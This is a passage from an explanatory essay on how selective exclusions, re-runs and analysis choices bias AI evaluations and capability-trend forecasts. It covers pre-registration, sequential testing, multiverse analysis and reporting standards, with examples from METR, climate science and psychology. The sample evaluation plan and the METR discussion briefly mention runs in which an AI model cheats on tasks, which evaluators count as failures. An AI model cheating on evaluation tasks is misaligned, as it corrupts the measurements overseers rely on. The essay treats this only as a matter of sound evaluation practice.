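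Rahmstorf and colleagues found a second source of exaggeration. Many analysts had fitted separate lines before and after the chosen date, which lets the temperature jump between them. When the lines had to meet in 2001, no temperature record showed a change of slope with even 80% confidence. They also rejected the opposite claim, that the record-hot years of 2014, 2015 and 2016 proved that warming had accelerated.

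Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues (2016), who defended studying the slowdown in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, called earlier tests of this kind "statistically sound" but objected to their comparison periods. A baseline of 1950 to 1999, for example, includes decades when greenhouse gases were rising more slowly and pollution was offsetting much of their effect, which makes later warming look normal. They argued that analysts should choose dates for physical reasons, and preferred a baseline of 1972 to 2001, when human influence on the climate grew fairly steadily and a slow natural cycle in the Pacific stayed in its warm phase. Warming from 2001 to 2014 was significantly slower than during that baseline.

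Physical reasons make a choice of dates less arbitrary, but Fyfe and colleagues gave theirs after everyone had seen the slow period. If it had started in 2004, someone might well have found a physical reason to start there. Their better evidence, which doesn't depend on a significance test, is that satellite measurements also showed slower warming and that, of 262 climate simulations, the ten that happened to have the Pacific in the right phase reproduced the slowdown.

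The two sides were partly answering different questions. Ed Hawkins, who worked on the Fyfe paper, wrote in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, on Climate Lab Book, that the underlying rate of warming probably hadn't changed, but that surface temperatures had clearly risen more slowly than models predicted and scientists needed to find out why. That is a good reason to study a recent fluctuation, but extending it into the future would make sense only if the underlying rate had changed.

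Later data did produce evidence of a change, but in the other direction. *Global warming has accelerated significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2026) found that warming had sped up substantially over the previous decade, and that the increase was statistically significant after removing the effects of known natural factors. One of the paper's two methods estimated the date of the change from the data, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015*. Adjusting for natural factors is a choice, but Foster and Rahmstorf had published a similar adjustment in 2011, so they are very unlikely to have devised it to fit the recent heat. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2026) more cautiously described "some evidence for acceleration". Rahmstorf had rejected acceleration nine years earlier, when the evidence was three hot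 years, and accepted it after a longer run of data.

### Unseen searching in AI research

AI researchers have at least as many choices as psychologists. People who develop a new method usually have to test it against existing ones themselves, and a paper is easier to publish if the new method wins. They can try several prompts, random seeds or versions of the testing software and report the combination in which the new method does best. They can also leave out benchmarks, or parts of benchmarks, on which it does badly. It is easy to spend weeks tuning the new method and an afternoon tuning its rival, perhaps without noticing. Tuning a method is a legitimate part of developing it if its rivals get similar attention, but researchers should not tune the test used to compare them.

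Even the definition of the task can change the result. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman describes researchers predicting how often people will share a social media post. If they predict whether a post will get at least 10 shares, their model is right nearly 100% of the time, because very few posts do. If they use the same data to predict the number of shares, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. The researchers could therefore report that sharing is almost perfectly predictable or mostly unpredictable, depending on which task they choose.

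Hullman and colleagues also watched six doctoral students in machine learning work on a prediction problem, and asked what they would have tried if the final test had gone worse than expected. Three described steps that could have made the test result unreliable, such as adjusting the model and re-running the test on the same data, although the students had just received an explanation of why such choices matter. Six people are too few to estimate how common this is.

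Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that the risk of bias is greatest when extra attempts are cheap and researchers have many defensible options. Experiments on how AI agents behave, for example when they negotiate or make economic decisions, meet both conditions. Another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies, and the researcher can vary the model, the prompt, the randomness setting and the treatment of refusals. Abandoned attempts don't appear in the paper. Experiments on people also offer many options, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many a researcher can try. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to run, but their questions and scoring are fixed.

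Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull someone's estimate towards it. Vaccaro tested language models under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question, outlier rule and other settings, and the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that all showed the human-like effect and present them as proof that it was robust.

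If no model anchored under any prompt, 2,430 tests at the 5% level would still give about 120 significant results on average, however much the tests overlapped. But some models probably do anchor under some prompts, so not all of this variation is noise. A selected result may therefore be real and replicate in its own set-up even though the general claim about language models is false, and re-running the published experiment would not reveal this.

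Horton and colleagues have argued that registering a plan for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds has little benefit. The low cost also helps critics, since anyone can try other prompts and models. Vaccaro replies that reviewers rarely have time to do this, whereas the original researchers already know what they tried. That seems right for most papers, although a prominent result will attract people willing to spend the money.

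### Why shared test sets have held up

By this reasoning, machine-learning benchmarks should have failed long ago. In statistical theory, test data should be kept private and used sparingly, but researchers put them on the internet and competed on the same questions for years. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a small set of test images, and that count excludes many unpublished attempts.

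Yet the rankings stayed largely the same, according to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Models that did better on CIFAR-10 generally also did better on ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, and rankings on ImageNet carried over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. The scores did not carry over, even between similar datasets. The rankings may have carried over because repeated testing inflated all the models' scores by similar amounts.

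The essay gives several reasons why rankings of current language models may be less reliable. These models train on much of the internet, so a weaker model can score higher because it has seen more material resembling the test. Giving every model the same extra training before the test can correct for this. Many rankings now combine scores from numerous tasks, and adding weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the best ones. As models overtake human graders, evaluators increasingly use other models as judges, and these tend to favour their own output.

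This history is even less reassuring for experiments on agent behaviour, because they often have no shared test. Forecasts have a different weakness, because a trend line depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, and the distances did not carry over. If developers of recent models have tuned more heavily to the tests than their predecessors did, the trend would be too steep even if every model were in the right order.

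## Fixing exclusions and re-runs in advance

Analysts can avoid this kind of bias by choosing their method before they see the results. Pre-registration means putting a dated plan of the analysis in a public archive, such as the Open Science Framework, before anyone has seen the results.

Pre-registration stops the results from influencing the method. It would remove the 15% average overestimate in the eight-model example, where the analyst kept the newest model only if it scored above the trend. The dated plan also lets readers see where the published analysis departs from it. An analyst who finds a fault halfway through can still drop the model, but readers will know that the decision was made after the analysis began.

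A method registered in advance can still be a poor one. On METR's January 2026 tasks, an analyst who registered a trend starting in 2019 would get a doubling time of 196 days, while one who registered a trend starting in 2024 would get 89 days, even if both followed their plans exactly.

### A sample plan for a trend estimate

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether time horizons will double faster in 2027 than every 131 days, the rate METR measured for models released since 2023. Before 2027 begins, the evaluator could register a plan for testing this.

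| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Data cut-off | Models released to the public between 1 January and 31 December 2027, with their scores as they stand on 31 January 2028 |
| Model versions | The first public version of each model, at its highest reasoning setting, with the agent software in use on 1 January 2027 |
| Which models count | Every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whatever its score |
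| Exclusions | Drop a task for all models if two reviewers who have seen no scores agree that nobody could complete it as written. Drop no models. |
| Number of runs | Six per task |
| Grounds for a re-run | A machine crash, a network failure or an error at the model's host. Restart up to three times. Running out of time or memory is a failure, not a crash. |
| Failed and cheating runs | If every restart breaks down, treat the run as missing and report how many there were. A run in which the model cheated counts as a failure. Repeat the analysis without the cheating runs. |
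| Stopping rule | Analyse the data once, in February 2028 |
| Primary analysis | Fit a least-squares line to the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon against release date. Announce a speed-up only if the whole 95% interval for the doubling time is below 131 days. |

The evaluator selects models by developer and release, so no score can affect which models are included. The cut-off applies to scores as well as models because later corrections can change old figures. The entry on re-runs lists specific faults, since a promise to "repeat faulty runs" would leave the evaluator free to decide what was faulty after seeing the scores. The plan simplifies by treating 131 days as exact, although it is an estimate.

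Writing the plan also lets the evaluator work out how large a speed-up would be detectable. Suppose the three companies release twelve models, evenly spaced through the year, and the models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The margin of error on the growth rate would then be about 1.1 doublings a year. A doubling time of 131 days is 2.8 doublings a year, so the evaluator could announce a speed-up only if the fitted rate were at least 3.9, or a doubling time of 94 days or less. With two years of data at the same pace, a doubling time of 116 days would be enough. It is better to know this in advance, because after an inconclusive result the evaluator may be tempted to try other starting dates.

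### What the existing proposals require

People who build predictive models usually can't name their final method in advance, because they find it by training several. The registration form by Jake Hofman, Jessica Hullman and colleagues therefore has two parts. Before training anything, Hullman explains, researchers record the prediction problem, the variables, how they will build and transform the dataset, the measure of success and the baselines. After training, but before opening the test data, they record the method they have chosen. A forecaster could do something similar by choosing a curve on data up to one date, registering it and then testing it on later models.

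Plans are often vague. When the six doctoral students tried the form, several needed reminders to specify how they would measure success and transform the data. Hullman warns against treating registration as a guarantee of good science, since it still relies on researchers being honest about what they have already tried.

Experiments on AI agents need a more detailed plan. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template record exact model versions, word-for-word prompts, randomness settings, retry limits and a rule for handling refusals and malformed answers. If they intend to test several models or prompts, they must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards.

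Researchers must also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried. Vaccaro includes this requirement because researchers could otherwise try many analyses and register only one that works. They can still lie, but Vaccaro argues that an auditable record makes lying riskier. Disclosure lets readers know that a search took place, but only new data can undo its effect on the results.

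In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a six-phase procedure for evaluating any kind of AI: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and review. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the planning phase and explain any departures from it in the final report. Public registration makes it harder to write the plan after finishing the study, because reviewers may request changes that are no longer possible.

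PREP-Eval is fairly permissive, though. The registration may be private, so outsiders may be unable to compare the plan with the report. In one step of the analysis phase, evaluators also explore the data, look for unexpected patterns and adjust the analysis plan. This lets them choose analyses after seeing the data, which pre-registration is supposed to prevent, so readers should treat any analysis changed at that step as exploratory.

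*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments that randomly give some people AI and compare their performance with others'. Its 33 guidelines include fixing the model version, running sensitivity analyses, and setting the significance threshold for new causal claims at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This stricter threshold gives some protection against false positives even when researchers make choices after seeing the data. Ten independent tests at 0.005 have about a 5% chance of producing at least one false positive, the same as a single test at 0.05.

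The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on benchmark tests of language models. Under the draft, evaluators should define their objectives and then choose benchmarks that meet them. *PRML Tamper Evident Pre Commitment for AI Evaluation Claims*, a funding pitch for a tool that records evaluation plans, reports that the draft explicitly compares documenting criteria in advance to pre-registration.

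The guidance still appears to be a draft. The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the initial version.

### When models change or something breaks

New models arrive so quickly that a plan naming a particular model may soon be out of date. Evaluators can instead register a rule for which future models will count. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) takes advantage of these frequent releases. It proposes that researchers who use language models to analyse data should finalise their method on current models, register it, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't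 have tuned the method to that model because it didn't exist when they registered.

The researchers tested this on two questions with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 scientific reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, using 100 pairs in which neither day tended to be lower. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a false finding when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

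When a combination produced a false finding on one model, the finding usually disappeared on the next model, in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues then registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven false findings from the previous model disappeared.

Much of this protection probably comes from getting a fresh result, not from anything special about a new model. In the diary test, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) were false findings, so if one model's results had no bearing on the next model's, about 76% of false findings would disappear by chance. The actual figure was 73%. In the reviews, only 12% of all results were false findings, but 26% of false findings recurred on the next model. Some prompts therefore seem to have caused the same error in successive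 models, which waiting for a new model can't correct.

The delay would usually be short, because the median wait for the next model is about 10 days. Thomas and colleagues also show that the plan needs to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether any new release qualifies. Under their own plan, they re-ran each invalid answer once with identical settings and dropped it if it was invalid again. They discarded a model's results if more than half of its answers were invalid.

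Rules like these can cover any problem the evaluator foresees. Vaccaro gives the example of a pilot that turns out too hard or too easy. The researchers could commit to giving the model more context if its accuracy is below 20%, and to using harder questions from a reserve set if its accuracy is above 90%.

But no plan can list every fault. When an unexpected one appears mid-run, the evaluator can add a dated amendment that describes the fault, the change, and which results anyone had already seen. An amendment written before anyone has seen a score is nearly as trustworthy as the original plan. A later one is less trustworthy, unless the person who decided on the change had not seen the scores.

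In the eight-model example, a colleague could check the newest model's logs for faults without knowing whether it had scored above or below the trend. Even if the colleague wrongly discarded a third of sound results, the forecast would not be biased upwards, because they would be no more likely to discard low scores than high ones. Blinding is harder with AI agents, since a run's log often shows whether the model succeeded. Removing scores and model names, and mixing in logs from older models, would help.

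If researchers wrote the plan after a pilot, the best remedy is to test it on data the pilot didn't use. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a test of an AI system for writing and revising content, in which the researchers used all their earlier cases only for diagnosis. Before the formal test, they fixed the dataset, scoring rules and stopping criteria, limited how many times they could modify the system, and committed to keeping every failed attempt. After opening the formal dataset, they could not tune a later version on it and then present the results as independent evidence.

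A benchmark's owner could likewise choose the exclusion rules using half of the tasks and apply them unchanged to the other half. This makes the test smaller, which matters most when there are few tasks. METR's January 2026 set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so half would leave about 15.

Some evaluators can't publish a plan in advance because it would reveal private tasks or unreleased models. They can instead publish a hash, a short code calculated from the plan's file that changes if the file changes. When they release the plan, readers can recalculate the hash to confirm that the plan is the original. But an evaluator could publish hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the one that gave a favorable result, so readers also need to know how many plans the evaluator registered.

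### Checking the data as they arrive

A single analysis in February 2028 is statistically safe, but an evaluator may not want to wait until then to report an alarming model that appears in March 2027. Sequential methods allow repeated checks while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at a chosen level.

One way is to divide the permitted risk of a false alarm among the checks. In the earlier example, testing each new model at the 5% level gave a 19% chance of a false alarm within four models. Testing each at the 1.3% level instead reduces that chance to 5%. The threshold for the eighth model then rises from about 1.07 doublings above the trend to 1.45.

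If there is no end date, the analyst can allow a 2.5% risk for the first new model and halve it for each one after that, so the total never exceeds 5%. But the threshold for the eighth new model would be 0.02%, so only a jump of more than 3.5 standard deviations would count. An analyst who expects to monitor new models for years should spread the risk more evenly.

When each check includes all the earlier data, the results overlap and the thresholds can be less strict. The simulated researcher who tested after every tenth observation per group had a false-positive rate of 14%. Pocock's method, which comes from medical trials, would cut that to about 5% by using a threshold of 1.6% at each of the five checks. The O'Brien–Fleming method sets an extremely strict threshold at the first check and relaxes it to about 4% by the last. It suits an evaluator who wants to stop early only for overwhelming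 evidence and wants the final analysis to be nearly as sensitive as a single planned test.

Votes on a leaderboard arrive continuously, so an analyst may want to check after every one. A betting argument makes this possible. Start with one unit of imaginary money and, before each vote, stake a tenth of the current amount on model A at even odds. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses for A, the amount is

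$$M = 1.1^{\,w} \times 0.9^{\,l}$$

If the models are equally good, every bet is fair, and no stopping rule can raise the expected amount above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is therefore at most one in twenty, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at 20 would expect to end up with more than 1. So the analyst can check $M$ after every vote, declare A better as soon as $M$ reaches 20, and be wrong at most 5% of the time when the models are equal.

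With the 540 wins and 460 losses from the earlier voting example, $M$ is 20.1, which is just enough. At that point the method requires a lead of 80 votes, whereas a single one-sided test planned for exactly 1,000 votes would require only about 52. The required lead is larger because the analyst can stop at any time. The method does not protect against the analyst also choosing which votes to delete, so the plan still has to include the exclusion rules.

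### How well registration works in practice

The best evidence comes from psychology, where some journals publish registered reports. The journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the results exist, so neither the researchers nor the editors can select for a positive finding. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

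Registration may not explain the whole gap. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may choose to register a report when they doubt a hypothesis. But a 96% success rate is still hard to believe. Vaccaro cites a large project that repeated published psychology studies, in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results but only 36% of the repeats did.

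Registering a plan without that review gives weaker protection, because a plan does little for readers unless someone compares it with the published paper. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 early registered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none.

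Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) were much more open about departing from their registered plan. For *Frontier Lag*, an audit of AI research, they identified 18,574 papers that tested language models. They then measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best available at the time. After registering the plan, they replaced the AI model that extracted the data with a cheaper one, left two planned variables out of one analysis and did not report a planned set of alternative analyses.

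They also continued past a stopping point they had registered. The project could go ahead only if two people's judgments of which main model each paper had tested reached an agreement score of at least 0.80. The score was actually 0.68, but the calculation at the time gave 0.90, so the work continued. They later corrected the coding rules but did not repeat the two-person check, although the plan required them to. Readers can judge how much this matters because they can compare the study with the plan. However, the paper states only that the plan was registered before the manuscript was posted, which doesn't establish that it was registered before the results were known.

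The audit also shows how strongly a registered rule can affect a result. Most papers didn't say when their tests took place, so the plan was to assume they took place 180 days before publication. On that assumption, the median paper's model was 10.45 ECI points behind the frontier. Assuming no delay gives 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay gives 3.83.

Another analysis compared models with stronger ones from the same family released within 90 days of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were exactly 90 days apart in the dataset, and this pair supplied 2,588 of the 4,014 comparisons. OpenAI's date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which excludes the pair and lowers the median difference from 12.63 points to 8.54. Registering the limit prevents researchers from choosing it for its result, but they still needed a sensitivity analysis to see how much the median depended on a one-day difference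 in a release date.

Pre-registration is still rare in AI evaluation. Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has said it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. Public plans from the large AI companies are hard to find. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) note in *Reproducibility* that AI research venues do not require pre-registration, and that pre-registration workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 attracted few submissions.

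The PRML funding pitch cites a database called Evaluation Cards, which had no pre-registration entry for any of its 635 benchmarks. The empty entries don't prove that there were no plans, because Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026) fill in the records from published documents and leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems.

Some evaluators already commit to parts of a plan in advance. METR had decided to count cheating as failure before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and Epoch AI chose its main measure of forecast error before comparing growth curves. Publishing such rules with a date, before the next model is released, would take little effort and let outsiders check that the rules came before the results.

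## Reporting every run and every defensible analysis

Most published results have no registered plan, and nobody can write one afterwards. But the analyst can still run and report every defensible analysis, so readers don't have to guess what the analyst would have done with different data.

### Running every combination

In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the choices an analysis requires and the defensible options for each. They then run every combination that makes sense and show the spread of results. Gelman and colleagues introduced the name in 2016. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, explain that it began mainly as a tool for criticism. Its first target was a study linking women's fertility to their religious and political attitudes. The study's first sample gave a significant result for religiosity (p = 0.012), but only 7 of 120 reasonable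 ways of preparing the same data gave a significant result. The choices included whether to leave out women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates.

Specification-curve analysis adds a standard chart and a test to the reporting of every defensible analysis. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), the psychologists who wrote "False-Positive Psychology", applied it in *Specification Curve* to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The original researchers had left out the two deadliest storms, Katrina and Audrey, after first running the analysis with them. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) object in *Specification curve analysis* that those deaths were real, so changing the statistical model would probably have been better than ignoring valid data.

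They listed other ways to handle extreme storms, measure femininity, adjust for damage and so on, which gave 1,728 analyses. *IPMAN* (2026) points out that there would have been only 144 without the exclusion rules, so the choice of which storms to drop multiplied the number of analyses by 12.

The chart sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and shows below each one the options that produced it. The estimates ranged from one fewer death for a feminine name to 12 more. Of these 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were significant. The journal had published four letters from critics, each arguing for a different analysis, and Simonsohn and colleagues noted that nearly 1,700 analyses could have supported such a letter.

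### Could chance produce the whole set?

The analyses share data, so counting the significant ones isn't enough to show whether names and deaths are linked. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms, which breaks any real link between names and deaths but leaves everything else intact. They did this 500 times, running all 1,728 analyses on each shuffled dataset. At least 37 analyses were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffles, so the 37 in the real data could easily have occurred by chance (p = 0.85).

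A second example, an experiment on hiring, held up much better. Researchers had sent employers fictitious CVs, some under distinctively Black names. All 90 analyses found fewer replies to the Black names, and 85 were significant. Shuffled data almost never produced that many significant results. The agreement on direction was much weaker evidence, because similar analyses of the same data tend to agree. By the test's arithmetic, about a quarter of the shuffled datasets also gave 90 results in the same direction.

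*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports 200 estimates, 198 of them negative. It reasonably uses them to describe how sensitive the result is, and does not count the significant estimates as evidence.

Testing all the analyses together also protects against a faulty statistical method, because the fault affects the resampled data too. In a simulation by Simonsohn and colleagues, individual regressions gave false positives more than 40% of the time, compared with about 5% for the joint test.

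### Twelve estimates of one trend

The same steps work for a trend in AI progress. We can add two smaller models to the eight-model example, in quarters 3 and 6, each one doubling below the trend line. The analyst must then choose a starting quarter (0, 2 or 4), whether to keep the surprising last model, and whether to count every release or only record-setting models. These choices produce 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 estimates.

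| Models counted | First quarter | Doubling time in months, last model in | Doubling time in months, last model out | Forecast for quarter 11, last model in | Forecast for quarter 11, last model out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| Records only | 2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 |
| Records only | 4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| Every release | 0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
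| Every release | 2 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Every release | 4 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |

The forecasts differ by up to 3.7 doublings, a factor of 13. The estimated doubling time is below three months in all six estimates that include the last model and in none of the six that exclude it. The case for a speed-up therefore depends entirely on that model, and reporting only the median forecast of 11.1 would hide this. The starting quarter hardly changes the average forecast, but the other choices matter more when the data start later. The forecasts span 1.5 doublings when the data start in quarter 0 and 3.7 when they start in quarter 4.

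The right comparison here is with steady progress, not with shuffled dates, because shuffling would remove the whole trend. If the smaller models normally sit one doubling below the line and every model scatters with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the average of the 12 slopes would have a mean of 0.96 doublings per quarter and a standard deviation of 0.12. The actual average is 1.04, and chance would produce one at least that high about one time in four.

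### METR's alternative curves

METR applied much of this approach to AI forecasting in its March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions. It tried 11 alternatives to its standard success curve. One gave every AI model the same slope, another capped the chance of success at 99.5% to allow for mistakes on trivial tasks, and a third averaged the results of tasks of similar length.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. As described earlier, failures on easy tasks flatten the curve. Without that flattening, the curve stays above 80% up to longer tasks but falls to 50% at shorter ones. The published intervals cover most of the results, but this is only mildly reassuring because the intervals are so wide.

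METR then used cross-validation to check which curves predicted best. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. For each AI model, METR left out one family, fitted the curve to the rest and used it to predict that family's results. Leaving out single tasks would have made prediction too easy, because similar tasks would have remained in the data.

The curve with a common slope did best, which suggests that the noise from estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit. Several others, including the standard curve, did nearly as well, so cross-validation gave METR some basis for preferring one curve but ruled out few of the others. It is also least informative about very long tasks, because the task set has few of them and none over 30 hours.

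METR also gave results for four of the curves on all tasks and on private tasks only, after correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths. It reported how much each correction changed the horizon, so readers can work out the uncorrected figures. The corrected and uncorrected figures together give 16 estimates of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, in hours.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, corrected |
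|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (from survival statistics) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The published figure of 12 hours is the highest of the 16, so it isn't a middling estimate. The curve that predicted best gives a horizon 30% lower. This doesn't prove that 12 hours is too high, because both the correction and the exclusion of public tasks are open to doubt. The correction also brings the curves much closer together, so the choice of curve matters less than it first appears.

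### What an evaluation report should disclose

Nobody can include a deleted run in a multiverse analysis. An evaluation report should therefore give:

- every run, including failed, restarted and abandoned ones, with its date and the exact model version;
- each exclusion, with its reason, its date and whether the person who made it had seen the score;
- the result with and without each exclusion;
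- earlier versions of any revised score, and why it changed;
- the raw result of every attempt at every task, so that others can try choices the evaluator didn't consider.

Existing schemes cover only part of this list. Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues' standard records, cover an evaluation from design to publication. To help readers judge whether someone else could repeat a result, they show whether the model's randomness setting and output limit are given. For agents, they also show whether the software, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run are given. None of these fields would reveal that an evaluator had kept the best of ten runs, and the cards leave pilot runs and mid-run changes to other records.

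Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and 96.5% lacked at least one of these basic details. Every agent result lacked the plan and the limits. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the database held scores from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' entries contained none of the basic details, and the outsiders' entries contained 17% of them on average. Some of the missing details may appear in documents that the database didn't capture.

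Independent scores could partly make up for poor documentation, but they are rare. For 98.2% of the pairings, only one party reported a score. Where different organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that concentrates on the model version and how the researchers set it up. In their audit of academic papers, only 18.4% of full texts reported the test date. Only 21.2% of full texts on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on.

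The missing dates affect the audit's conclusion. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median model was 3.52 points behind the frontier. The 10.45-point gap mentioned earlier relies mostly on assumed dates. Papers that report dates may use newer models, so the true figure could be between the two or higher.

### Who chooses the list

An analyst can also choose which analyses count as defensible after seeing their results. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other rejected some of the first team's choices and found a substantial negative link between social media and girls' well-being.

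AI systems can now produce very long lists of analyses, but someone still has to decide which ones to include. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) started with about 6,000 AI-generated analyses and kept 4,392 after basic checks and a methodological review. A stricter or looser review would have left a different set. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) includes a specification curve that AI analysts produced using data from METR's randomised trial of how AI affects the time people take on programming tasks.

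Simonsohn and colleagues accept that experts will draw up different lists, but argue that it is harder to select a whole family of analyses unnoticed than to select one. The chart also helps people with different lists find the source of their disagreement. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), for example, charts for ten re-analysed papers mark the three choices that most often overturned each result. In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) recommend registering the list in advance and recording every rejected combination with the reason.

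A long list can also hide a good analysis among weak ones. In the 12-estimate example, the joint test gave odds of one in four. Comparing the last model directly with the line through the first seven gives about a one in sixteen chance of a miss that far above the line. The joint test is weaker largely because half of the analyses leave out the only evidence of a change. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (2022) argues more broadly that testing the median of all the estimates can lead to invalid conclusions, and proposes a Bayesian method instead.

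Some of the spread may come from mixing different questions. Short and colleagues distinguish analyses that are each defensible from analyses that are equivalent, meaning that they measure the same thing about equally well. By that standard, the 12-estimate grid should be split into two grids of six, one using record-setting models to measure how fast the frontier is moving and the other using all releases to measure how fast the typical model is improving. Even after the split, the speed-up depends on the last model in both grids.

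Counting analyses is therefore a poor way to reach a conclusion. It is better to find the choices that change the answer and argue about those, using cross-validation where the data allow it. Rohrer and colleagues value running many analyses but warn against taking the results too seriously, because hundreds of analyses can look persuasive even if many make no sense.

### Secrecy and outside reviewers

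Evaluators can let readers check an exclusion by publishing each task's code name, length and results. Nguyen and Fithian used data of this kind to refit METR's horizons. The text of the tasks can stay private, which matters because developers may train on published tasks and ruin the test.

Commercial secrets are harder to protect this way, because the scores may be confidential. A company can instead show them to an outsider. Anthropic shared unpublished material with METR for its review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR found that the report's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also criticised the survey's small sample, which made each answer have more effect on the result. METR published its original review beside an updated one and explained the differences, so readers can see what changed after Anthropic responded.

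METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk in question was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It judged the report's own evidence inadequate, which is some sign that a reviewer with privileged access can be critical. Readers still have to trust the reviewer's judgement, as they do with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic's pace. They would have to take less on trust if a company let the reviewer publish how many runs and models the company had excluded, and how much the exclusions changed the result, without revealing the scores.

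### Comparison with pre-registration

Pre-registration stops researchers from basing an analysis choice on the data, and reporting the results under every defensible choice shows how much that choice matters. Each practice can therefore reveal selective exclusions that the other misses.

| Selective exclusion | Pre-registration | Full reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the newest model because of its score | Prevents it, if the plan has an exclusion rule | Shows the result both ways |
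| Choosing a starting year after seeing the trend | Prevents it | Shows the other years |
| Registering a rule already known to favour one answer | Misses it | Shows what other rules would give |
| Re-running only after low scores | Prevents it, if the plan fixes the number of runs | Exposes it, if the record of runs is complete |
| Stopping when the result looks good | Prevents it | Exposes it only if the record shows when the evaluator looked |
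| Listing only favourable analyses | Prevents it, if the plan contains the list and no earlier results guided it | Misses it |
| Hiding a run or a pilot study | Misses it | Misses it |
| Never testing a model that might spoil the trend | Prevents it only if the plan says which models to test | Misses it |

Simonsohn and colleagues suggested in 2015 that researchers combine the two safeguards by registering the whole list of analyses. Researchers then can't pick a preferred analysis after seeing the results, and readers can see which choices the conclusion depends on.

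Neither safeguard works if an evaluator lies about what it ran. An outside reviewer could compare the reported number of runs with the evaluator's computing bills or the model provider's usage records, and investigate any unreported runs. The only real remedy for an untested model is for someone else to test it, which outsiders can do once the model is public but not while it remains inside the company.
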